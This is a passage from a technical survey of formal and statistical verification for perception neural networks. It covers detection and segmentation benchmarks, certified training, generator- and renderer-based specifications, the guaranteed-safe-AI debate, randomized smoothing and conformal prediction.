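The benchmark's property is that, for every permitted image, at least one box still predicts the original object with a confidence above a fixed threshold. A counterexample must therefore make every box fail at once. Showing that one particular box never fails would prove the property, but the property doesn't require this. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and one box's confidence can fall to 0.3 and another's to 0.4. Either box can fail, but if their confidences always add up to at least 1.1, one of them must be at least 0.55, so the property holds. To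 find this proof, the verifier has to track how the boxes depend on each other.

With an average limit of five minutes per problem, α-β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT 64 each, and PyRAT 50. These proofs cover missed objects but not false alarms, since the network may report any number of extra objects without violating the property. They also apply to the network's raw output, before the usual step that discards overlapping boxes.

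A stricter property limits how far a box may move. The standard measure is *intersection over union*, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and a verifier proves that no edge of the predicted box can be off by more than one pixel. The worst case is a predicted box of 8 by 8 inside the true one, which gives

64 / 100 = 0.64.

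This proves a requirement of 0.5 but not 0.7. The calculation involves products and a division, so a verifier needs nonlinear bounds to include it in the property, even if the detector uses only ReLUs.

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, pavement or pedestrian, to every pixel. The natural property to verify is local robustness at each pixel, and the result is the share of pixels whose class is proved stable. In 2021, Hoang-Dung Tran and colleagues extended star sets to segmentation networks, using a relaxed approximation that gives up precision for speed. Their method is now part of the verifier NNV. The share of proved pixels can be high even when the most serious failures remain possible, because a network could have 99% of its pixels proved stable and still miss a distant pedestrian who fills the other 1%.

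Other perception networks locate *keypoints*, such as the nose and wingtips of an airplane. Another program uses these to estimate the airplane's position and angle. The network produces a map for each keypoint, and the highest value on the map marks the keypoint's location. Earlier verifiers checked each keypoint separately. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) check them together, because their combined error affects the estimated position and angle.

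Suppose that program can tolerate a total error of four pixels across two keypoints. Checking each keypoint separately requires dividing this allowance in advance, perhaps two pixels each. These checks would reject a network that can misplace one keypoint by three pixels but never the other by more than one, although it meets the real requirement. Luo and Liu instead describe all the acceptable combinations of errors as a polytope. They compute a zonotope that contains every set of maps the network can produce, then use a mixed-integer solver to search it for maps whose peaks give an unacceptable combination. If there are none, the property is proved. If the solver finds some, the result is "unknown", because the zonotope also contains maps that the network can't produce.

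Luo and Liu report high verification rates, including at strict error limits where separate checks fail. Their input set is narrower than a box around the image because it contains only mixtures of the original and a chosen list of altered versions. With ten altered images, ten numbers describe each input, whatever the resolution.

Two other detection benchmarks in the 2026 competition are larger in some respects. CCTSDB-YOLO has 39 problems, and four tools solved them all, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. The competition's overview lists only two varying inputs for this benchmark, so the proofs don't cover independent changes to thousands of pixels. The Collins Aerospace benchmark, whose resolution is the closest to practical use, has about 1.2 million input values, as many as a 640-by-640 color image. Four tools solved all six of its problems, but every result was a counterexample,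 so the competition produced no proofs at that resolution.

### Training networks so that proofs succeed

Developers can make proofs much easier by changing how they train the network. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each training image. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst altered version of the image that an attack can find. *Certified training* reduces an upper bound on the error over all permitted alterations of that image.

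The simplest way to get this limit is interval bound propagation. The training program takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, then calculates the error as if all these scores occurred together. Intervals take little enough computation that the program can recalculate them at every training step.

The toy network y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2) shows both the benefit and the drawback of training that penalizes large interval bounds. With inputs between −1 and 1, its true maximum is 2, but its interval bound is 4. The simpler network y = max(0, 2x1) has the same true maximum, and its interval bound is exactly 2. The training pushes the weights toward networks like the simpler one. But that network ignores x2, so it loses information that a classifier might need. At (0, 1), for example, it gives 0, whereas the original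 gives 1.

Many current methods therefore combine the two goals. MTL-IBP, the method behind the competition's hardest image classifiers, minimizes

(1 − w) × (error on the worst image an attack finds) + w × (error limit from intervals).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. A higher value makes the network easier to verify but usually less accurate.

Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks this way, with what Ladner and colleagues describe as state-of-the-art results. His 60,000 runs of α-β-CROWN covered 10,000 test images for each network. In the table, the last column is what remains after subtracting the proved and unfinished cases from the correctly classified images:

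| Dataset and radius | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Unfinished | Correct but refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
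| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

The "proved robust" column gives the certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes, and ordinary networks classify more than 95% of its test images correctly. The standard network trained for a radius of 8/255 classifies only 57% of the unaltered test images correctly. This is still much better than the 27% achieved by the network that Tjeng and colleagues verified at the same radius.

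Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, against 66.04% for the standard one, but α-β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33% of the images for the wide network. If the wide network is robust on all of those images, its true figure is 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be the more robust of the two, and a faster verifier could raise its certified accuracy.

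Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second limit, and together these used about 35 days of machine time. Far fewer runs reached the limit at a radius of 8/255 than at 2/255, although a larger radius normally makes verification harder. This is probably because training for the larger radius restricts the networks more, which leaves fewer unstable neurons and also lowers accuracy.

In the 2026 competition, α-β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 problems that Kaulen selected for his *Challenging Certified Training* benchmark, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing, so the gap between basic and advanced tools on this benchmark is entirely in the proofs. α-β-CROWN had solved 42 of the 60 within 1,000 seconds in Kaulen's own runs, which is consistent with solving 38 in the competition with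 about six minutes each. The problems it did not solve in Kaulen's runs remain a useful target.

Certified training helps only developers who control the training and can accept the loss of accuracy, so it does little for a company that has already deployed a network or bought one from a supplier. Randomized smoothing, a statistical method, can work with larger networks, but its guarantee applies to a modified classifier that averages over noisy copies of the image.

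### How these networks compare with deployed ones

A 1920-by-1080 color video frame has about 6.2 million input values, roughly 2,000 times as many as a CIFAR image, 770 times as many as an input to the reduced YOLO network and 41 times as many as an input to VGG-16. Shrinking the frame to 52 by 52 pixels would make a proof easier, but a distant pedestrian might then occupy less than one pixel.

The gap in model size depends on the architecture. The ResNets in the competition are close to a design people use, though they take much smaller images. The vision transformers are much further from what people use. The smallest model in the 2020 paper that introduced vision transformers has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as either model in the benchmark. Attention also compares every part of an image with every other part, so doubling the image's height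 and width requires 16 times as many comparisons.

In terms of size and architecture, the old claim about perception is now about scale. Tools can prove local robustness for small convolutional classifiers and for a small detector. They can also prove some properties of tiny transformers, and of a large classifier when the input set is limited enough. No competition result proves that a full-size detector resists independent changes to every pixel of a high-resolution image.

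Even with faster tools, the property being verified would remain limited. Even a radius of 8/255 allows each color value to change by only eight brightness steps. Wang and colleagues list blur, rain, snow and changes in brightness among the disturbances that cameras encounter in practice. Brightening an image by ten steps takes it outside the allowed range. Moving a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel changes some values by all 255 steps, although a person would barely notice.

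The box of allowed pixel changes soon becomes useless as it grows. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a uniform gray image at 0.5 differs from every possible image by at most 0.5 per pixel. At a radius of 0.5, a network that was robust around both a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck would have to classify that gray image as both a cat and a truck. Benchmarks based on camera motion and image generators therefore replace the box with a set of images that could plausibly occur.

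## Specifying safety for perception models

To verify that a car's network never misses a pedestrian, an engineer would have to define the set X of all images the camera could produce with a pedestrian in view, and the set S of correct answers for those images. Nobody has written either definition, and faster tools would not solve that problem. This is the second reason for leaving perception models out of formal verification.

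### Two missing definitions

A pilot can check what "1,500 to 1,800 feet" means in an ACAS Xu property, but a perception network's inputs are pixel values, and no range of pixel values means "pedestrian". *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) argues that when a network imitates human perception, a formal specification of its task is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of specifying all images that show a car five meters ahead. Each image depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, as well as the distance.

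Verifying a network over a set of inputs that is certainly large enough, such as every possible combination of pixel values, does not help. Cheng and colleagues report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* that this always produces counterexamples. Experts reject them because they look nothing like what a camera would record, and some have no texture at all.

An engineer wants a specification to cover the inputs that the network will meet in operation. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call this set the *data manifold* in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. It usually has no precise mathematical definition, so most specifications instead cover small regions around the training images.

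The correct output is just as hard to define, because pixels alone do not always determine it. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus can produce nearly the same pixels as a real person standing there. Even a complete list of possible images would not define the correct output for each one.

Cordeiro and colleagues divide a proof about a whole program into three steps:

1. The network has some property, stated in terms of lists of numbers.
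2. Any network with that property solves the task, stated in terms of real objects.
3. Any program that uses such a solution is safe.

The *embedding gap* is the mismatch between a network's numbers and the objects they represent. It appears even when a program codes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, because a verifier usually allows every value in between, although 0.97 means nothing. For an aircraft controller, relating the numbers to physical quantities may only require converting units. For a pedestrian detector, it would require a definition of a person in terms of pixels, which nobody has.

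Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the whole machine instead, as engineers do for many controllers. For example, an automatic braking system must keep a moving car a minimum distance from every obstacle. This requirement doesn't define what a pedestrian looks like. But proving that the system meets it requires knowing which images the camera could produce in each situation, so the verifier still needs X. Seshia and colleagues had derived constraints on a network's inputs from such requirements, but they describe these constraints as a guide for finding counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

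### What local robustness leaves out

Local robustness avoids both definitions only by assuming that every input in a small box around a labeled image has the same label as that image. A test set of 10,000 images gives 10,000 such boxes, but the next frame from a moving camera will usually lie outside all of them.

Critics add that small, independent pixel changes are not the main danger on a road or runway. Seshia and colleagues note that some misclassifications matter much more than others, and that an attack on a network may have little effect on the machine that uses it. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, object that pixel noise does not cover changes such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway. *DeepCert* (2021) describes a method for verifying image classifiers against changes relevant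 to where they will be used. It reports that a classifier's accuracy depends on the type of change, so a buyer who compares networks only by their resistance to pixel noise may choose the wrong one.

Defenders of pixel robustness reply that small disturbances can make the whole machine fail. Katz, Corso and colleagues cite earlier work that found sequences of image noise that could steer a taxiing aircraft off the runway. Defenders also argue that robustness needs its own check. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because it concerns inputs that are not in the data.

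Verification tools can also remain useful after the property they were built to check is replaced. Tjeng and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that nobody had yet defined the set of images that look similar to a given one. But their verifier can handle any set of images that is a union of polytopes, including the sets produced by some kinds of blur.

These replies justify research on pixel robustness and its use where an attacker can tamper with the image. Pixel robustness still can't replace a requirement about pedestrians, because a detector could be robust around every test image and still miss every pedestrian in a yellow raincoat.

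### Verifying the last layers over learned features

Cheng and colleagues tried to verify the requirement that a network developed by Audi must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. The network takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. It serves as a standby for the usual system that detects objects and lane markings.

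Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a constraint on pixels, so researchers trained a small classifier to recognize it, using images that people had labeled. The classifier's input is the values of neurons near the end of the Audi network. The verifier checks whether any values of those neurons make the classifier report a right-hand bend while the remaining layers produce a dangerous suggestion. Every image produces some set of values at that point, so checking all possible values covers every image without analyzing the earlier layers. The remaining layers used only ReLUs and batch normalization, so an exact mixed-integer method could analyze them.

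Allowing those neurons to take any value would include combinations that no real image produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron on the training data, which came from one stretch of the German A9 highway in varying weather and lanes. These ranges were often still too coarse. Suppose two neighboring neurons each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. Separate ranges would still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. Recording the smallest and largest difference between neighbors excludes such cases.

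With these limits, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and suspected that the network itself was at fault. For other conditions, the method failed before verification began. A classifier trained to recognize vehicles in the next lane did little better than chance, probably because the network had already discarded that information, which its output did not need.

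The proof holds only if the neurons stay within the recorded limits and the classifier recognizes every right-hand bend, including bends it has never seen. A monitor in the car can check the first condition for every image and warn if it fails, but no monitor can check the second.

Cheng and colleagues also give a statistical version of the guarantee for an imperfect classifier. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. This probability can be misleadingly high because it includes images without right-hand bends. If 10% of images show such a bend and the classifier misses one in 50 of them, then γ is 0.2% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.8%. But it holds for only 98% of the images that show a right-hand bend, which are the ones where it matters.

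This proof applies more directly to the real camera than most do, because it covers any image the camera records, provided that the monitor raises no alarm and the classifier is right about the road.

### Putting an image generator in front

Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a neural network that draws pictures. Their controller keeps an aircraft near the center of a runway, using images from a camera on its wing. It estimates the aircraft's distance p from the center line and its heading error θ, then sets the steering angle φ by the formula

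φ = −0.74 × (estimated p) − 0.44 × (estimated θ).

The verification has four steps:

1. Train a generator that takes p, θ and two extra numbers and draws a matching picture of the runway. The extra numbers stand for everything else that can vary, such as how much of a center-line dash is visible.
2. Connect the generator's output to the controller's input. The result is a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.
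3. Divide all positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, and bound the steering angle that the combined network can choose in each cell.
4. Use the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

The input set is now easy to write, for example "within 10 meters of the center line and 10 degrees of the right heading". The safe set is the runway. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere in this input set settles into a small region near the center within 16 seconds. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error never leaves it.

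All of this holds only for images the generator can produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-meter stretch of runway and reduced to 8 by 16 gray pixels. They left other weather and times of day for later work. The verifier needed a plain ReLU network, so they first trained a more capable convolutional generator and then a simpler one to imitate it. Another simple generator, trained by a different method, produced only images of the gaps between the center-line dashes. A proof based on that generator would not have covered any image with a dash in view, and the omission would not have been visible from the proof itself.

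Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore measured how well the generator covers the training images, using a verification method to find the closest picture the generator could produce to each one. Their chosen generator came much closer than the one that missed the dashes. But it is unlikely to reproduce any training image exactly, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover any of them. One remedy would be to also verify robustness to pixel changes around every generated picture, within a range large enough to include the real images. The researchers suggest combining pixel changes with the generator's variation in future work.

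They also changed the set of images after seeing their first verification results. The generator often drew flawed pictures when the extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so they reduced that range from ±1 to ±0.8. A proof about badly drawn runways would be of little use, and the smaller range hardly affected how well the generator covered the training images. But the change shows how much the result depends on judgments about which pictures count as realistic.

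### Larger generators and longer proofs

Cai and colleagues kept the generator but reduced two sources of error in the analysis. The original method bounded the steering angle separately from the aircraft's state, which lost the connection between them. It also rounded the result outward to whole cells after every control step. Cai and colleagues analyzed the generator, the controller and the equations of motion together, for up to three steps at a time. On the taxiing problem, analyzing two steps at once reduced the final region from 661 cells to 240.

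Rounding was a bigger problem in their second case, a car that must brake before hitting a stopped vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 meters and speeds up to 30 meters per second into 10,000 cells, each 60 centimeters long. A car moving at 0.3 meters per second travels only 1.5 centimeters in one 0.05-second control step, but rounding outward still counts the whole next cell as reachable. After enough steps, the analysis reports a possible crash. When it analyzed one step at a time, it could not prove any cell safe for the convolutional controller, even with the other vehicle far away and the car almost at rest.

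Analyzing two steps at once proved 384 cells safe, and analyzing three proved 2,669. Simulations produced crashes from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Letting the controller act five times per second instead of 20 cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%. The controller drove slightly worse, but it was easier to verify because each step moved the car far enough for rounding to matter less.

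Cai and colleagues also verified a version with transformer layers, proving 5,707 cells safe and leaving 7.8% undecided. They describe this as the first reachability analysis of a closed loop with convolutional and transformer layers. In both versions, four numbers between −0.01 and 0.01 represent everything in the scene except the distance. Using wider ranges or more numbers would require faster tools. Cai and colleagues state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

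The annual competition has two benchmarks of this type. One is the taxiing problem from the section on known safe sets, in which the output must stay close to the value given by a linear formula. It uses the combined generator and controller network from Katz, Corso and colleagues, so the verifiers that solved it only had to handle four inputs, not arbitrary pixel values.

The other, called cGAN after the type of generator, generates a picture of an obstacle at a given distance and checks that a second network, the *discriminator*, estimates nearly the same distance from the picture. The discriminator helped train the generator by distinguishing its pictures from real ones. A proof therefore shows that two networks trained together give consistent results, but not that either is right about a real obstacle.

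### Describing how an image may change

Another approach starts from a real, labeled image but replaces the box of pixel changes with a change that could happen to a camera. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an early tool, VeriVis, which covered 12 changes, including rotation, brightness and smoothing. Each change had few enough possible settings that VeriVis could test them all, which amounts to a proof for those settings.

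Camera movement is continuous, so testing cannot cover it in the same way. The MetaRoom benchmark uses dense 3D scans of indoor scenes to calculate what a camera would see from slightly different positions. The networks sort the objects in these images into 20 classes. According to Ladner and colleagues, the permitted movements are around 0.00001 meters along one axis or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second moves 0.00001 meters in about seven millionths of a second. If each proof covered 0.00001 meters in either direction, one meter of movement for a single object would require 50,000 proofs.

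The movements are so small partly because of how the benchmark passes them to the verifier. It records the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and these ranges define a box. The box lets all 5,376 input values of the image vary independently, although a single number, the camera's position, determines them all. As the movement grows, the box contains more images that no camera position could produce.

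*Structural robustness*, which Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, define for changes such as filtering, keeps those connections. Take a row of four pixels with values 0, 0, 255 and 255, and let t be the strength of a blur that mixes each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbors. For t between 0 and 1, the middle pixels become

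second pixel = 85t

third pixel = 255 − 85t

At full strength, both have changed by 85 brightness steps. A box with that radius would also include images in which every pixel changes by 85 steps in either direction, and hardly any network would be robust on all of them. The blur is described by one number, t. For a fixed image, its formula is linear in t, so it can be added as a layer at the front of the network, and a ReLU network with this layer is still piecewise linear.

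Duong and colleagues' tool, VeriS, builds such layers automatically and passes the result to existing verifiers. It handles changes that apply the same filter everywhere or vary it with position. On 5,508 problems about images, audio and health data, it verified 78% of the specifications. The proof models the camera with a formula, so its realism depends on how closely the formula matches a real lens. The proof also still depends on a labeled starting image.

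A network can learn from examples how to make image changes that have no convenient formula. In the competition's distribution-shift benchmark, a generator takes a handwritten digit and a few numbers that describe a distortion, then produces the distorted digit. The verifier must prove that a classifier still recognizes it. The benchmark's only distortion is a slant, which a formula could also describe, so it tests the method on an easy case. Learning from examples would be more useful for fog or dirt on a lens, but the proof would again cover only the distortions the generator had learned to produce.

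The table gives α-β-CROWN's results in 2026 on the four benchmarks that replace ordinary pixel noise with something more meaningful:

| Benchmark | What can vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | distance to an obstacle, and random numbers for the rest of the scene | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Taxiing | position, heading and two numbers for the rest of the scene | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Distribution shift | the form of a learned slant | 64 | 8 | 0 |
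| MetaRoom | pixel ranges from a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |

It solved 251 of these 253 problems, compared with 732 of the 915 in the pixel-noise benchmarks of the previous section. The comparison is rough because several pixel-noise benchmarks exclude easy cases and the networks here are small. Still, the verifiers can already solve nearly all of these four benchmarks, and harder versions would need richer descriptions of what a camera can see.

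### Bounding a renderer

Computer graphics offers such descriptions. A *renderer* R computes an image R(s) from a scene s, which lists objects, their positions and the camera's location. Seshia and colleagues used this idea to define *semantic robustness*, which requires f(R(s)) and f(R(s′)) to be similar whenever the scenes s and s′ are similar, however different the pixels are.

A renderer R can supply the missing definitions of the input set X and the correct answer for each image. X becomes the set of images R(s) for a range of scenes s, and the correct answer comes from s, which specifies whether the scene contains a pedestrian. Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed building specifications from simulators for this reason.

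Yang and Rinard had already used a similar method in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They divided the possible states of a simple, exactly modeled world into small tiles, bounded the sensor inputs that each tile could produce, and compared the network's possible outputs with the true values. This bounded the network's error for every state in that world. By 2019, then, researchers had verified the correctness of perception networks, not just their robustness, but only in worlds simple enough to describe exactly. Katz, Corso and colleagues object that complicated real settings often have no exact formula for computing the image from the state.

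Richer scenes also make the mathematics difficult. In a simple camera model with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 meters tall appears 85 pixels high at 20 meters and 81 pixels high at 21 meters. If the person can be at any distance in between, about four rows of pixels may show either the person or the background. For distances of 20 to 30 meters, the number of uncertain rows grows to 28, a third of the figure. A verifier that treats each pixel separately would then include images in which the person is striped with background. To avoid this, it must either split the distances into narrow ranges or track how each pixel depends on distance.

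*Abstract Rendering* (2025) takes the second approach. It calculates linear bounds on the image for a continuous range of camera positions, much as CROWN bounds a network's output. The scenes consist of *Gaussian splats*, soft colored blobs that a program fits to photographs of a place. The method needed new bounds for inverting a matrix and for sorting the blobs by their distance from the camera, which is necessary because nearer blobs hide those behind them. It handled scenes with up to 750,000 blobs.

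Because the blobs come from photographs, the proof can cover a particular real street, but only a reconstruction of it as it looked when photographed. If it rains or a van parks at the curb, the real images may fall outside the bounds. With a renderer, unlike a learned generator, an engineer can read the scene description and see that it contains no rain.

### Bounding the perception error

Engineers can also leave images out of the proof. They assume a limit on the error in the perception network's estimates, then verify the controller for every error up to that limit.

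The taxiing formula shows how this works. Suppose the network overestimates p by e meters and θ by g degrees. Once the aircraft is rolling straight along the runway, θ and the steering angle are both zero, so

0 = −0.74(p + e) − 0.44g, which gives p = −e − 0.59g.

Constant errors of 1 meter and 5 degrees can therefore push the aircraft about 4 meters off center, which is safe because the edge of the runway is 10 meters away. A larger error in one estimate is acceptable if the other estimate is more accurate. The same principle applies to errors that change over time, but they require a full reachability analysis.

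This derives the perception network's safe set from the width of the runway, without defining what a runway looks like. Luo and Liu's acceptable combinations of keypoint errors, described in the previous section, are a safe set of the same kind. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for learning such error limits from a finite set of images, while ensuring that the machine stays safe under any error within them.

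The proof about the controller applies to any camera, real or simulated, if the error stays within the limit. Proving that it does for every image the camera might record is the original verification problem, and X is still undefined. In practice, engineers measure the error on sample images, and statistical methods can turn those measurements into a bound that holds with high probability.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

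The same difficulty is central to a wider debate about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that developers give quantitative safety guarantees for powerful AI systems. Each guarantee would have three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *specification* of which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple's coauthors include Seshia, as well as Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples, and Barrett, who helped create Reluplex.

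The taxiing proof is a small example of this plan. The generator and the equations of motion form the world model, and staying on the runway is the specification. The verifier is a bounding method, and it is the only one of the three parts that is largely a computational problem.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that the other two parts are available for the most important dangers. He argues that a proof establishes facts about symbols, and that these facts apply to the world only if the symbols describe it accurately. He thinks biological and social systems are too complex to model that well, and that nobody can measure their starting conditions precisely enough. On this account, better provers would not help much, even if AI systems wrote the proofs.

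Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to be imperfect. It may include uncertainty and may be deliberately cautious, covering more outcomes than can really happen. This works well where physics sets firm limits. An engineer can bound how fast an aircraft turns without knowing the exact state of its tires, and the proof remains valid if the bound is generous enough.

For camera images, nobody has shown how to be cautious in this sense. The set of all possible images includes everything a real camera will capture, but it is too large to prove anything useful about, and no one can show that a generator or renderer covers all of those real images. Dickson's objection is therefore strong for perception, even though the machine is simple and the specification is only to stay on a runway. The best partial answer so far is the monitor in Cheng and colleagues' method, which can warn the driver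 when an image violates one of the assumptions but cannot make the assumptions true.

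## Statistical guarantees where proof does not scale

An engineer who cannot prove a property of a large perception network can still run the network on many random inputs and derive a statistical guarantee from the results. *Randomized smoothing* builds a new classifier from the network and guarantees that no small change to a given image will change the new classifier's answer. *Conformal prediction* leaves the network unchanged, but its guarantee covers only most inputs. Neither method depends on the network's internal structure, so both work on transformers and other designs whose outputs are hard to bound.

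### How smoothing turns votes into a radius

To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the original network f on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. It returns the class that f outputs most often.

Suppose f gives class A on a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, and an attacker then moves x by a Euclidean distance r. The guarantee follows in three steps:

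1. For a given p, the attacker does best when a flat boundary, perpendicular to the direction of the move, separates the images that f calls A from the rest.
2. Along that direction the noise is an ordinary normal distribution, so the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of it lies.
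3. The move brings the image closer to the boundary by r, which lowers A's share of the votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as r is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019. With σ = 0.5 and p at least 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. An attacker who moves the image by 0.5 can cut A's share to 61% but can't change the answer. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) states the full theorem, which also uses the runner-up's share. If the runner-up gets at most 5% of the votes, the radius rises to 0.73.

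On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 can change a single value by 163 brightness steps, or all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 color image by less than half a step each. The radius therefore doesn't cover the box with a radius of 1/255, where every value can change by up to one step. That box radius is one of the smallest used in the competition's image benchmarks.

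Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the method estimates it. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and 10,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on its share with 99.9% confidence. A lower bound of 0.9 requires about 9,090 of the 10,000 votes. If the lower bound is not above one half, the method abstains. The number of copies also limits the radius. At σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies certifies a radius of only 1.6, and 100,000 copies raise it to 1.9.

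Like a deterministic proof of local robustness, the guarantee covers every image within the radius, but it has two weaknesses. It applies to g, so it does not protect a car that runs f once per frame. It can also be wrong if the sampled votes were unrepresentative. At 99.9% confidence, certifying 50,000 images could produce up to 50 false certificates on average.

### Results on ImageNet

The theorem holds for any network, but the radius is useful only if f can recognize very noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At σ = 0.5, a smoothed network classified only 0.4% of unaltered images correctly if it had been trained without noise, and 56.5% if it had been trained with noise.

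Another remedy, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, is to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues did the cleaning with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise. The cleaned images still differ from real ones, so Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for noise that the diffusion model handled badly and trained the classifier on the results. Their system combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. The table shows certified accuracy at different Euclidean radii:

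| Method | Unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, trained with noise | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| UCAN (asymmetric noise), trained with noise | 65.3% | 58.9% | 50.1% |
| Diffusion denoising, classifier fine-tuned | 76% | 68% | 59% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 74% | 64% |

The first two rows come from Lin and colleagues. The last two come from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who tested only 100 images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Even so, these figures are for ordinary photographs and networks far larger than the classifiers for which α-β-CROWN proved full local robustness.

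Lin and colleagues report 58.2% at a radius of 0.5 for their own method, which needs no training with noise. The method approximates how noise would affect the scores and samples from that approximation instead of from the noisy network, so the confidence level doesn't account for error in the approximation. In their own table, direct sampling found that smoothed networks trained without noise were almost always wrong, which is a reason to doubt the approximation.

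### The cost, and cheaper guarantees

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used up to 100,000 noisy copies of each image to certify it. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. Lin and colleagues needed over 11 minutes to certify one tiny image with a compact network on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer.

A developer can avoid sampling by building the network so that its output never changes by more than its input does. If the top score leads every other score by m, no input change smaller than m/√2 can alter the answer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, with deterministic guarantees. ANITI (2026), an AI research institute in Toulouse, proposes the same design for segmentation. Size therefore doesn't rule out a proof, but the developer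 has to choose an architecture that makes the proof easy.

Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the sampling with a quick test, such as checking whether the top score on one noisy copy of an image exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a separate set of images so that, on average, an attacker can both change the answer and pass the test on at most 5% of future images.

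On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of predictions with 2,000 runs of the network per image. The quick test certified 56% with 51 runs, 50 of which were used to choose the answer. The measured error rate was 2.3%. Combining the two, with full smoothing only where the quick test failed, certified 72% with an average of 829 runs. The guarantee still covers any change within the radius, but it holds only on average across images, so passing the test doesn't prove that a particular image is safe.

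### Conformal prediction and reachable sets

Conformal prediction draws random inputs, gives each a score, and uses one of the highest scores as a limit for the scores of future inputs. For the toy network, the score can be the output y. If the limit is the second-largest output from 8,000 points drawn uniformly at random from the input square, it will usually be about 1.999. On average, 99.975% of new points drawn the same way stay within this limit. But the input (1, 0) gives 2, which is above the limit, and an exact verifier would find it.

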